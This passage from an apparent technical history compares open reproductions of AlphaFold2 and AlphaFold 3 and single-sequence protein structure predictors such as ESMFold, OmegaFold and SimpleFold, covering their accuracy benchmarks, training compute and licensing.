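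In the most extreme experiment, one model learned from 15,400 chains made mainly of helices and another from 21,100 made mainly of sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on domains that contain plenty of helices and sheets. The helix-trained model predicted a helical water-channel protein from rice well, but on a human protein made of sheets it failed to form proper sheets and inserted a helix that does not exist. The sheet-trained model made the opposite mistakes. In both models' predictions, even the badly formed parts followed roughly the right path through space.

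Proteins made mainly of helices contain some sheets, and proteins made mainly of sheets contain some helices, so each model had seen a few examples of the structure its training set was meant to exclude. The experiment is still strong evidence that the network learns local relationships between sequences and shapes rather than only memorising whole folds.

A small, varied part of the PDB was enough to get close to AlphaFold2, so data was even less of an obstacle to catching up with DeepMind than it had seemed. A company could not have protected such a lead by having somewhat more structures than its rivals.

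This conclusion does not carry over easily to other molecules. The PDB had only 1,664 RNA structures when the group did this work, and the 1,000-chain experiment does not prove that this would be enough. Even the models trained on few chains received full alignments, drawn from databases with billions of sequences. Those alignments carry a great deal of structural information on their own, and researchers could predict some contacts from them before anyone trained a network on structures. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold2 learns to predict structures from alignments rather than from single sequences, and that nobody has shown that its design works where this evolutionary information is missing.

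### Uni-Fold

DP Technology began work on Uni-Fold earlier than its preprint suggests, creating the code repository on 7 December 2021, less than five months after DeepMind's release, according to the project notes preserved in ecosyste.ms' *Uni-Fold-jax*. The company took DeepMind's program, added the missing training code and changed the network slightly.

On 22 April 2022, DP Technology reported that Uni-Fold had reached 86% lDDT-Cα on the CASP14 targets, slightly above AlphaFold2. Outsiders could then use the improved model only through the company's drug-design service. The company released a PyTorch version on 1 August 2022, and within days Li, Liu and colleagues described it in *Uni-Fold* as "a thoroughly open-source platform" for building new models. Uni-Fold's developers put their training speed at about 2.2 times AlphaFold2's on similar hardware. They also said they had retrained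 AlphaFold-Multimer, with accuracy equal to the original's or better. OpenFold, by contrast, could predict complexes only with the numbering trick.

The company measured the accuracy itself, on proteins from a competition that had ended more than a year earlier, so the figure is weaker evidence than a blind test would be. But the developers clearly understood the training procedure in detail, because they caught an error in OpenFold. When a protein produces an unusually large adjustment to the weights, AlphaFold2's training scales that adjustment down. OpenFold instead scaled down the adjustment for the whole batch. In Uni-Fold's experiments, AlphaFold2's method gave slightly better accuracy.

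### HelixFold

Baidu published HelixFold in July 2022, a year after DeepMind's release. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2022) again worked from DeepMind's code, rebuilding AlphaFold2 in PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own neural network software. They trained it from scratch on the same mixture of PDB structures and predicted structures that DeepMind used.

HelixFold's developers tested it against AlphaFold2 on 87 CASP14 domains and on 371 CAMEO proteins from September 2021 to February 2022. On CAMEO, HelixFold's average TM-score was 0.8885 and AlphaFold2's was 0.8862. HelixFold was slightly behind on GDT_TS, with 86.6 against 86.8, and about a point behind on a stricter version of that score. On the CASP14 domains, its lDDT was 0.793, compared with 0.802 for AlphaFold2. The largest difference is about one point out of 100, close enough to call parity, although AlphaFold2 scored higher on most of the measures.

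OpenFold, Uni-Fold and HelixFold all drew on DeepMind's paper and prediction code. Their success shows that the two together were enough to reproduce the training, but no one has tested whether the paper alone would have been enough.

### From eleven days to ten hours

DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on 128 TPU cores for 11 days, seven for the first phase and four for fine-tuning. Adding chips does not automatically shorten training, because batches much larger than 128 proteins make the network less accurate or stop it from learning. With one protein per chip, the limit is therefore 128 chips, and using more requires several chips to share a protein.

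In HelixFold, one GPU updates the alignment table while a second updates the pair table, and they exchange results after each block. Cheng and colleagues from the National University of Singapore, the company HPC-AI Technology and other institutions posted FastFold in March 2022. It instead divides each table into strips across the GPUs. Attention in AlphaFold2 runs along either the rows or the columns of a table. During row attention, each GPU can process its own rows independently. Before column attention, the GPUs exchange pieces so that each has complete columns.

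Cheng and colleagues estimated that FastFold could complete the full training in 67 hours, using 256 A100s for the first phase and 512 for fine-tuning. They multiplied the time per training step by the number of steps, and did not measure the accuracy of a finished model. FastFold is therefore a tool for retraining AlphaFold2 rather than another replication of it. Wang and colleagues calculated HelixFold's training time of 7.5 days the same way, but they also trained and tested a model.

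NVIDIA engineers went furthest in speeding up training. In *ScaleFold* (April 2024), Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues started from OpenFold's training code and investigated why extra GPUs brought so little benefit. Splitting each protein across four GPUs with FastFold's method, for instance, had made training only 1.57 times as fast.

The GPUs spent much of the training time waiting. Each training step consists of more than 150,000 small operations, and the GPUs often sat idle until the main processor dispatched the next one. The engineers merged many of these operations and recorded whole sequences of them, which the GPUs could replay without the main processor dispatching each one. The GPUs also had to wait for data. About one batch in ten took much longer to prepare than the rest, because its proteins were long or had large alignments, and this delayed all the GPUs. ScaleFold trains on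 whichever batch is ready and returns to the slow one later.

With these changes and up to 2,080 of NVIDIA's newer H100 GPUs, ScaleFold finished the first phase of training in under ten hours, reaching an lDDT-Cα of 0.9. The same phase took DeepMind seven days. Neither time includes fine-tuning. The paper also reports a 7.51-minute benchmark run, which started from a partly trained network and stopped at a lower accuracy.

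| System | Date | Hardware | Training time | Chip hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | July 2021 | 128 TPUv3 cores | 11 days | about 33,800 |
| FastFold | March 2022 | 256, then 512 A100s | 67 hours (estimate) | 20,738 |
| HelixFold | July 2022 | 128 A100s | 7.5 days (estimate) | 23,188 |
| HelixFold with more GPUs | July 2022 | 256, then 512 A100s | 5.3 days (estimate) | 40,063 |
| OpenFold | November 2022 | 44 A100s | about 7 weeks | about 50,000 |
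| ScaleFold, first phase only | April 2024 | up to 2,080 H100s | under 10 hours | under 20,800 |

The chip hours are only roughly comparable, since a TPU core, an A100 and an H100 do different amounts of computing in an hour. The estimates also tend to be lower than the hours a real project uses. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full OpenFold run takes 33,328 GPU hours and Cheng and colleagues estimate 25,774, while OpenFold's developers report about 50,000. Both estimates cover only the first phase and one round of fine-tuning. OpenFold's developers also ran the third phase and fine-tuned a second set of models without templates, which probably explains much of the difference.

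Faster training sometimes took more computing. HelixFold's quicker option saves a little over two days but uses 73% more GPU hours. ScaleFold's ten hours of training used up to 20,800 H100 hours. An H100 ran the original training code 1.66 times as fast as an A100, so this is equivalent to up to about 34,500 A100 hours, roughly twice what HelixFold needed for the same phase. A company that can borrow 2,000 GPUs for an evening can use ScaleFold to cut a week's wait to one night. A laboratory with 44 GPUs gains more from the merged operations, which speed up training on any number of chips.

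## ESMFold and OmegaFold, which predict from a single sequence

RoseTTAFold, ColabFold and the retrained versions of AlphaFold2 all need a multiple sequence alignment to work well. In July 2022, a year after DeepMind released AlphaFold2, two companies posted preprints on predictors that take only the protein's own sequence. ESMFold came from Meta, and OmegaFold from Helixon, a much smaller company. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2022) reported in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model* that ESMFold ran up to 60 times as fast as the best existing methods.

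Both systems replace the alignment with a protein language model. ESMFold is about as accurate as AlphaFold2 on many proteins and far less accurate on difficult ones. It is less independent of DeepMind than its design suggests, because Meta trained it partly on AlphaFold2's predictions.

### Filling in hidden amino acids

A language model for text can learn by predicting words that its developers have hidden from it. Meta's protein language model, ESM-2, learns the same way from amino acids. Lin, Akin and colleagues, in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, the version that Science published in March 2023, describe the training. They hid a random 15% of the residues in each sequence and had the network predict them from the rest. If M is the set of hidden positions and xᵢ the true amino acid at position i, the network minimises

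L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | visible residues), summed over i in M

The sequences came from UniRef, a public database, and ESM-2 saw about 65 million different ones. It never saw an alignment or a structure.

This training can still teach the network about structure. Residues that touch tend to change together, so a network that has learned this pattern can better predict a hidden residue from the visible ones. AlphaFold2 gets the same information from an alignment, and it needs a new one for every protein. ESM-2 stores such patterns in its weights for millions of protein families.

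Perplexity measures how uncertain the network is about the hidden residues. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct amino acid. A network that gives every correct amino acid a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, and one that treats all 20 amino acids as equally likely has a perplexity of 20. If p is 0.5 at one position and 0.05 at another, the perplexity over the two is 1/√(0.5 × 0.05), or about 6.3, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among roughly six equally likely amino acids.

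### Contact maps in the attention weights

ESM-2 is built from attention layers, which calculate how much information each residue takes from every other residue. For a protein of 300 residues, this gives tables of 300 by 300 weights. Other researchers had already noticed that the large weights in protein language models tend to connect residues that touch in the folded protein.

Lin and colleagues converted these tables into a contact map with a simple linear formula. To measure the map's accuracy for a protein of L residues, they took the L most likely long-range contacts and counted how many were real. Larger models produced much more accurate maps, even though they had learned their attention weights from sequences alone.

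How quickly predictions improved with model size depended on how many relatives of the protein were in ESM-2's training data. Fairly small models did about as well as large ones on proteins with many relatives, but accuracy on proteins with few relatives was still rising at the largest size.

### From 8 million to 15 billion parameters

The group trained ESM-2 at six sizes, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Perplexity on about 500,000 clusters of sequences kept out of the training data fell from 10.45 for the smallest model to 6.37 for the largest.

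To see whether the models also contained information about exact atomic positions, the researchers trained a small network on PDB structures to convert ESM-2's internal representations into coordinates. With the largest model, the predictions had an average TM-score of 0.72 on 194 CAMEO proteins and 0.55 on 51 CASP14 proteins. These scores were 14% and 17% higher than with the 150-million-parameter model, so a hundredfold increase in size raised the TM-score by less than 0.1.

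Predictions for individual proteins often improved in jumps as the model grew. The error on one CAMEO protein, 7QQA, fell from 7.0 to 3.2 Å between the models with 35 million and 150 million parameters, and changed little before or after. The error on a CASP14 protein, T1056, fell from 4.0 to 2.6 Å only at the last step, from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters.

Across the models, the correlation between perplexity and average TM-score was −0.99 on CASP14 and −1.00 on CAMEO. Any two averages that improve steadily with model size will correlate strongly, so the correlations across individual proteins are more informative. Lin and colleagues measured these with the finished ESMFold and found −0.71 on CASP14 and −0.52 on CAMEO. Perplexity is therefore a useful but rough guide to whether a prediction will be good.

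### From ESM-2 to a folded protein

ESMFold runs the protein's sequence once through the 3-billion-parameter version of the language model ESM-2 and passes the model's internal representations to a "folding trunk" of 48 blocks. Each block updates two tables, one with an entry per residue and one with an entry per pair of residues. An eight-block structure module then converts the result into atomic coordinates. The trunk and structure module repeat this process three times before producing the final structure.

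Like AlphaFold2, ESMFold has 48 blocks, a pair table with triangle updates, a structure module and recycling. Its blocks are simpler because they process one sequence instead of an alignment.

Meta's researchers trained ESMFold with AlphaFold2's loss functions, and they thank OpenFold's developers in their paper. The original ESMFold program needed OpenFold's software to run. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, removed that dependency in its own version.

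The resemblance matters for accuracy too. On the same CAMEO proteins, ESMFold had an average TM-score of 0.83, well above the 0.72 that the much larger language model reached with only a structure module. The two systems also differed in their training data, so the trunk may not explain the whole gap. A cleaner test, on a small version of ESMFold with eight blocks, showed that both the trunk and the language model improve accuracy, and that the language model contributes more. The lDDT on CAMEO was 0.74 with both, 0.66 without the trunk and 0.58 without the language model.

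### Close on CAMEO, far behind on CASP14

Lin and colleagues tested ESMFold on proteins whose structures came out after May 2020, the cutoff for its training data. They ran AlphaFold2 with its usual alignments and templates.

| Average TM-score | ESMFold | AlphaFold2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 CAMEO proteins | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 51 CASP14 proteins | 0.68 | 0.85 | not given |

On CAMEO, ESMFold was about as accurate as RoseTTAFold and slightly less accurate than AlphaFold2. On the harder CASP14 proteins, its average TM-score was 0.17 lower than AlphaFold2's.

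ESM-2's perplexity explains much of the difference. It averaged 5.7 on the CAMEO proteins and 10.0 on the CASP14 proteins. On the 18 CASP14 proteins with a perplexity below 7, ESMFold and AlphaFold2 differed by less than 0.03 on average, and never by more than 0.1. The other 33 must therefore account for almost all of the gap. ESMFold's average shortfall on those works out to roughly 0.25, which is often the difference between an accurate model and one that gets only the general shape right.

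On the CASP14 target T1057, ESM-2 had a perplexity of 4.4, and ESMFold scored 0.98 to AlphaFold2's 0.97. On T1074, another CASP14 target, the perplexity was 16.6, close to what random guessing would give, and ESMFold scored 0.64 to AlphaFold2's 0.93. A score of 0.64 still usually means the fold is roughly right.

Users can often tell from ESMFold's confidence score whether a prediction is accurate. On CAMEO proteins where the score was above 0.7, ESMFold's average lDDT was 0.83, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold2. Users can therefore screen many proteins with ESMFold and run AlphaFold2 on those with low confidence scores.

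Lin and colleagues also ran AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold on single sequences, and both did far worse than ESMFold. They concede that this test is artificial, because DeepMind did not train AlphaFold2 to work that way. The test shows that a network designed for alignments doesn't work well without them, but it is little help to a biologist choosing between the systems.

### Twelve million AlphaFold2 predictions

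ESMFold was trained on about 325,000 structures from the PDB and about 12 million more that Meta's researchers predicted with AlphaFold2. They could do this only because DeepMind had released AlphaFold2's weights. This distillation set was much larger than OpenFold's, which had about 270,000 predicted structures.

The researchers retrained the small version of ESMFold without AlphaFold2's predictions and report a slight loss of accuracy. The main paper gives no separate figure for this experiment, but says that it and several others, such as removing the triangle updates or recycling, each lowered the lDDT by between 0.01 and 0.04. ESMFold would clearly have worked without AlphaFold2's predictions.

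But ESMFold's remaining gap to AlphaFold2 on easy proteins is also about a few hundredths, so without the predictions it might not have counted as close. The experiment may also understate how much the full network gained, because it used eight blocks instead of 48, and a larger network can usually make better use of extra data.

AlphaFold2 predicted those 12 million structures from alignments, so ESMFold depends on alignments through its training data, even though users don't have to supply one.

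Meta developed ESMFold in its own laboratory, without outside funding. The model is good evidence that another large company could come close to AlphaFold2 with a partly different approach once DeepMind had published its method. It is weaker evidence of what a university could have done, since few universities could train a 15-billion-parameter model.

### 617 million structures in two weeks

ESMFold's main advantage is speed. It predicts the structure of a 384-residue protein in 14.2 seconds on one V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. A single AlphaFold2 model takes about six times as long, and about 60 times as long for shorter proteins. These figures exclude AlphaFold2's search for related sequences, which ESMFold skips.

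Meta used this speed to predict the structures of proteins from metagenomics, the sequencing of DNA directly from soil, seawater and other environments. Most of these proteins come from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. ESMFold predicted more than 617 million structures, covering 99% of a large public collection, in two weeks on a cluster of about 2,000 GPUs. That is about four seconds of GPU time per protein. ColabFold needed 98 seconds per protein for its microbial batch, though the hardware and the proteins were different. At that rate, the same job would have taken 2,000 GPUs nearly a year.

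Meta published the predictions as the ESM Metagenomic Atlas. About 225 million of them, or 36%, have high confidence scores. The researchers compared a random sample of one million of these with the PDB, and 12.6% resembled no known structure, which suggests there are about 28 million such structures among the high-confidence predictions.

Most of the atlas is less reliable. About 59% of the predictions, including the high-confidence ones, meet a looser standard of "good confidence", and the rest do not. ESMFold's speed matters little to someone who wants the structure of one important protein, since AlphaFold2 takes only a few minutes. But that speed made ESMFold the practical choice for hundreds of millions of proteins, even though it is somewhat less accurate.

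### OmegaFold

In *High-resolution de novo structure prediction from primary sequence*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022) present OmegaFold as the first method to predict accurate structures from a single sequence. Most worked at Helixon, and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Westlake Laboratory in Hangzhou.

OmegaFold has the same general design as ESMFold. Its language model, OmegaPLM, has as many layers as an earlier Meta model with about 650 million parameters, so it is probably several times smaller than ESMFold's. The developers made its training harder by sometimes hiding five to eight consecutive residues, or half the protein.

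The language model's output passes through 50 layers of a network called the Geoformer, which helps make the predicted distances geometrically consistent, as AlphaFold2's triangle updates do. Wu and colleagues checked each layer's output and found that the first 20 layers removed most of the inconsistencies, while the predicted contacts became much more accurate. A structure module then produces the coordinates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the Geoformer resembles AlphaFold2's Evoformer, and they also adopted AlphaFold2's frame-aligned point error.

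OmegaFold's training data is more independent of AlphaFold2 than ESMFold's. Wu and colleagues list only experimental structures: about 110,000 chains from the PDB and a collection of single domains.

OmegaFold's reported accuracy is about the same as AlphaFold2's. On 146 CAMEO proteins from early 2022, OmegaFold's average lDDT was 0.82, compared with 0.86 for AlphaFold2 and 0.75 for RoseTTAFold. On 29 difficult CASP proteins, OmegaFold and AlphaFold2 both had an average TM-score of 0.79, and RoseTTAFold had 0.81.

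The CASP result looks doubtful, because RoseTTAFold does not normally beat AlphaFold2. A set of 29 proteins is small enough for a few odd cases to change the order. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, give scores for a larger set of 70 CASP14 proteins and for 183 CAMEO proteins. They work at Apple and compiled the comparison to test a predictor of their own, SimpleFold. These are average TM-scores:

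| Model | Needs an alignment? | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | yes | 0.864 | 0.802 |
| RoseTTAFold | yes | 0.780 | 0.654 |
| ESMFold | no | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| OmegaFold | no | 0.805 | 0.693 |
| ESM3 | no | 0.746 | 0.534 |

On this larger CASP14 set, OmegaFold scores about 0.15 lower than AlphaFold2 and slightly lower than ESMFold. The claim of equal accuracy is not true for difficult proteins. OmegaFold was still a considerable achievement for a small company, especially since the company did not have AlphaFold2's predictions to train on.

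### SimpleFold

Apple's SimpleFold, from September 2025, dropped most of what ESMFold and OmegaFold had kept from AlphaFold2, including the pair table, the triangle updates and the special module for geometry. It uses the standard transformer blocks found in text and image generators, and it generates a structure from a sequence much as an image generator produces a picture from a caption.

The method is called flow matching. During training, the program takes the true atomic positions x and a random cloud of points ε, and mixes them:

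xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the finished protein at t = 1. The network takes the mixture and the amino-acid sequence as input and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise towards the protein. To predict a new structure, the program starts with random positions and moves them in small steps along the predicted directions. Different starting points can lead to different structures, which helps with proteins that change shape.

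Unlike AlphaFold2's structure module, SimpleFold has no built-in way of handling rotation. Its developers rotated the training structures at random so the network would learn that orientation doesn't matter.

They trained versions with 100 million to 3 billion parameters. On CASP14, the average TM-score rose from 0.611 for the smallest to 0.720 for the largest. The largest scored only slightly higher than the 1.6-billion-parameter version, which reached 0.712. Its lead can't be attributed to size alone, because it trained on about 8.7 million structures while the others trained on about 2 million.

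SimpleFold and ESMFold both get their sequence information from the 3-billion-parameter language model ESM-2. Their folding networks are very different, but they reach nearly the same accuracy, with one slightly ahead on CASP14 and the other on CAMEO. This suggests that the triangle updates are not essential at this level of accuracy, and that the gap to AlphaFold2 exists mostly because ESM-2 lacks information about difficult proteins. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a plain transformer could match AlphaFold2 if it had an alignment.

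Apple's researchers could build SimpleFold without AlphaFold2's architecture partly because AlphaFold2 had already produced so much training data. Only about 160,000 of SimpleFold's training structures came from experiments. The rest were predictions from the AlphaFold database and Meta's atlas, and the model that produced Meta's atlas had itself learned from AlphaFold2.

### Do these models need evolutionary information?

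In nature, a protein folds without any information about related proteins. Wu and colleagues infer from this that evolutionary information "should not be necessary" for predicting its structure, but OmegaFold itself learned from a huge collection of sequences that evolution produced. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that the language model recovers evolutionary information from the sequence, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

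The evidence suggests that these models still need evolutionary information, because they predict proteins with many known relatives better than proteins with few. ESM-2's contact maps were less accurate for proteins with fewer relatives in its training data, and Elofsson's review found that both ESMFold and OmegaFold do much worse on such proteins. Tu's blog post *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (2026) describes the same pattern in some general-purpose chatbots, which predict the next amino acid better in larger protein families.

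T1074 also fits, because ESM-2's high perplexity suggests that it had learned little about that kind of protein, yet AlphaFold2 predicted it well. One possible reason is that AlphaFold2 searches environmental databases with billions of sequences, while ESM-2 trained on UniRef, which lacks many of them. AlphaFold2 can also benefit from a newly discovered relative as soon as someone adds it to a database, whereas a language model has to be retrained.

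Wu and colleagues, however, found OmegaFold more accurate than AlphaFold2 on orphan proteins, which have no known relatives, and on the fast-changing loops that antibodies use to bind their targets. Alignments help little with either. They also retrained AlphaFold2 to work from single sequences, and it was still less accurate than OmegaFold. So a language model can be the better choice for proteins without a good alignment, even though it predicts them less accurately than familiar ones.

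ESMFold's atlas suggests something similar. Of the million high-confidence predictions that Lin and colleagues sampled, 33,521 were for proteins with no match in UniRef90, a version of the database that ESM-2 learned from. The network had apparently carried over patterns from other families. OpenFold's experiments with missing folds also showed that a network can learn local rules that apply to unfamiliar proteins. But the sample contained only confident predictions, so we can't tell from it how often ESMFold fails on proteins without a match. Nobody has determined most of these structures by experiment, either.

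Single-sequence predictors don't require the user to search for related sequences, but most of the information they use still comes from related sequences in the language model's training data.

### From Meta to a startup to a charity

ESMFold's developers left Meta. Alexander Rives, who led the work, went on to lead a startup, EvolutionaryScale. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the charity of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, combined its biomedical research under the name Biohub in November 2025 and acquired EvolutionaryScale at the same time, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's philanthropic venture unveils AI world model for drug discovery*. Rives is now Biohub's head of science. Eight of the 15 people who wrote the ESMFold paper also co-wrote its 2026 successor, according to the author list in Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*.

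At EvolutionaryScale, the group first built ESM3, which both predicts structures and generates new proteins. In Apple's comparison, ESM3 was much less accurate than ESMFold, scoring 0.534 on CASP14.

The next language model, ESM C, again learned from sequences alone. Its largest version has 6 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the largest ESM-2. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* nevertheless reports that the new models predict contacts as well as or better than much larger earlier ones. Training on more data, about 2.8 billion sequences, probably helped.

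On 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which combines ESM C with a structure network that generates coordinates from noise. It can predict complexes that include DNA, RNA and small molecules, and anyone, including companies, can use the code and weights. Biohub published an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures with it, nearly twice as many as in Meta's atlas.

Biohub's main accuracy claim for ESMFold2 concerns antibodies bound to their targets. According to *ESM Cambrian*, a news summary by Neurohive, ESMFold2 predicted 50% of these complexes acceptably from single sequences on the FoldBench benchmark, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3 with alignments. This lead is small, and it comes from the developer's own tests on a task where alignments help least. For protein complexes in general, Biohub claims first place only when ESMFold2 also uses an alignment.

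ESMFold's successor, ESMFold2, can use alignments. Biohub's documentation for the model, *ESMFold2*, recommends adding one for difficult targets. A separate, faster model lacks that option. ESMFold2 also trained on structures from the AlphaFold database. A footnote in *ESM*, Latent Space's introduction to a podcast interview with Rives, calls ESMFold2 a distillation of AlphaFold that still depends indirectly on alignments.

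## AlphaFold 3 and its reproductions, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 DeepMind pulled ahead again with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and RNA. DeepMind shared much less than it had in 2021. It published the paper without code, and the licence on the weights still excludes commercial use. Other groups nevertheless came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy within months. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that had developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, reported much better results from a new system but did not explain how it works.

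### From proteins to whole complexes

AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of single proteins, and AlphaFold-Multimer predicted those of groups of proteins. Most drugs, however, are ligands, small molecules that bind to a protein. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a single network that predicts complexes of proteins with ligands, DNA, RNA, ions and chemically modified residues. At about the same time, Baker's laboratory built RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which handled much the same range of molecules, so DeepMind's lead this time was in accuracy rather than scope.

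AlphaFold 3 still searches for related sequences, but it relies on their alignment less than AlphaFold2 did. Only four blocks process the alignment. Another 48 then process the table of pairs, in which each protein residue and each ligand atom is a separate unit.

A diffusion module then builds the structure from random atomic positions in small steps, much as SimpleFold does. During training, the program shifts the atoms of a known structure by random amounts, and the network learns to recover their true positions. It learns local chemistry from small shifts and overall shape from large ones.

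AlphaFold2's structure module treats amino acids as rigid units, so it doesn't suit arbitrary chemicals. Abramson and colleagues had also found that removing most of the module's complexity reduced AlphaFold2's accuracy only slightly. They therefore dropped the module, along with any built-in treatment of rotation.

A diffusion network can generate neat-looking but false structure in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this problem by training AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, which shows such parts as long, loose loops.

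DeepMind's main test for drug-like molecules was PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–ligand structures released in 2021 or later. For this test, DeepMind trained a separate version of AlphaFold 3 on structures released by September 2019, so its training data did not include the test structures. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand has an RMSD below 2 Å once the binding pockets are superimposed. AlphaFold 3 clearly beat Vina, a standard program for fitting ligands into proteins, even though Vina started from the solved structure of the protein and AlphaFold 3 only from its sequence. It also beat RoseTTAFold All-Atom by a wide margin. Google's launch announcement, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*, reported a 50% improvement over the best traditional methods.

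The paper reports several of the model's weaknesses. In 4.4% of the PoseBusters predictions, AlphaFold 3 got the ligand's handedness wrong, building part of it as a mirror image. On ten RNA targets from CASP15, it did not match the best entry, which had help from human experts. On antibodies, its accuracy kept improving as the team ran the model up to 1,000 times per target and picked the prediction with the highest confidence score.

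### A website instead of code

The paper's supplement describes the model in pseudocode, but DeepMind did not release the program or its weights in May 2024. Instead, it opened the AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial use. Human Progress' *alphafold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of lifes molecules* quotes the launch statement, which offered scientists "the majority of its capabilities". However, users could choose only from a fixed list of common ligands, so they couldn't model new drug candidates, the capability drug companies wanted most. Isomorphic Labs was already using the model for drug design with pharmaceutical companies.

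The server also limited how many predictions a user could make, and by 2025 the limit was 30 a day, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. At that rate, repeating DeepMind's 1,000 runs on a single antibody would take more than a month.

Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter to Nature, objecting that the journal had published a result nobody could check or build on without the code. Days later, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months.

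DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's inference code in November 2024 and announced it in *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), a note in Nature dated 27 November. As in 2021, it did not release the training code. Anyone can download the program, but researchers have to apply to DeepMind for the weights and may use them only for non-commercial work. Separate terms cover the model's predictions and forbid using them to train a similar model. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of AlphaFold 3 on different kinds of chip, cites both sets of terms as they stood in November 2026, and neither had changed since 9 November 2024.

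The new terms prohibit training on AlphaFold 3's predictions, as OpenFold, RoseTTAFold2 and ESMFold did with AlphaFold2's. They also hinder comparisons between models. *BioEmu2* (2026) left AlphaFold 3 out of its tests "for licensing reasons".

### Rebuilding from pseudocode

Nobody had tested whether outsiders could have retrained AlphaFold2 from the paper alone, but two groups came close to such a test with AlphaFold 3 by releasing reproductions before DeepMind released any code.

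Baidu, which had already retrained AlphaFold2, published HelixFold3 at the end of August 2024. It released the weights and prediction code for non-commercial use, but not the training code. It reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's on common ligands, nucleic acids and proteins.

Chai Discovery, a San Francisco startup, released Chai-1 in September 2024. The company reported a 77% success rate on the PoseBusters benchmark, one percentage point above AlphaFold 3's. It first limited the downloadable model to non-commercial use and later switched to the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. It did not release the training code.

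Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in mid-November 2024. DeepMind's code had come out only days earlier, too recently for Boltz-1 to have depended on it. The researchers published the training code and the weights, both free for commercial use. The review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes Boltz-1 as similar in function to Chai-1, but faster and able to run with less memory.

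In *Pearl* (2025), the drug-discovery company Genesis Molecular AI compared its private model, also called Pearl, with others on Runs N' Poses, a set of recent protein–ligand structures. Boltz-1x, a refined version of Boltz-1, succeeded on 74.3% of them and AlphaFold 3 on 74.4%. The comparison is a useful check on Boltz-1 because Genesis wanted Pearl to beat both models and had no obvious reason to favour one over the other.

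A good description was therefore enough to get very close to AlphaFold 3. This doesn't prove that AlphaFold2's paper would have been enough in 2021, because by 2024 the groups also had three years of experience with AlphaFold2's code and its retrained versions.

### Protenix, RosettaFold3 and OpenFold3

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Protenix in January 2025, with training code. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes an updated version from February 2026, Protenix-v1, which has 368 million parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. ByteDance claims that Protenix-v1 is the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 on a range of benchmarks with the same training cutoff, model size and amount of computation per prediction. Without those conditions, a model could outperform AlphaFold 3 just by training on newer structures or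 making more attempts.

Baker's laboratory released RosettaFold3 in August 2025, again with training code and a licence that allows commercial use. Its developers claimed to have narrowed the gap between AlphaFold 3 and the open models, but not to have closed it.

The OpenFold consortium took longer, releasing the code and weights of a preview of OpenFold3 under the Apache licence in late October 2025. Walters wrote in a blog post the following week, *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, that the preview aims to reproduce AlphaFold 3 accurately, whereas Genesis was trying to improve on it. A second preview was available by November 2026. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) uses predictions on Runs N' Poses from seven models, including AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix, three versions of Boltz and the second OpenFold3 preview. These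 predictions are public, so anyone can rescore them.

### Boltz-2 and binding strength

In 2025, MIT researchers and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2, which predicts how strongly a molecule binds, called its binding affinity, as well as the structure. Drug designers need to know both, and chemists usually calculate affinity with slow physics-based simulations. AlphaFold 3 does not predict affinity, so an open model had moved ahead of DeepMind's published one in this area.

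Boltz-2's structure predictions are harder to compare with AlphaFold 3's because its training data runs to June 2023, almost two years past the cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and most of the reproductions. A test protein from 2022 would not have been in AlphaFold 3's training data but might have been in Boltz-2's. The BioEmu2 paper excludes Boltz-2 from its comparison for this reason.

### Nearly level on familiar proteins

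The developers ran most of the tests above themselves. In independent tests, the best open models also came close to AlphaFold 3, at least on familiar kinds of protein.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* covers 551 complexes of one coronavirus protein, Mac1, with different small molecules. In the 489 complexes that the researchers could compare, AlphaFold 3 placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its true position in 449, Boltz-2 in 444 and Chai-1 in 440. DOCK3.7, a conventional program, did so in 392. The ligands were unlike those in the training data, but the criterion was loose, because a ligand can meet it while pointing the wrong way.

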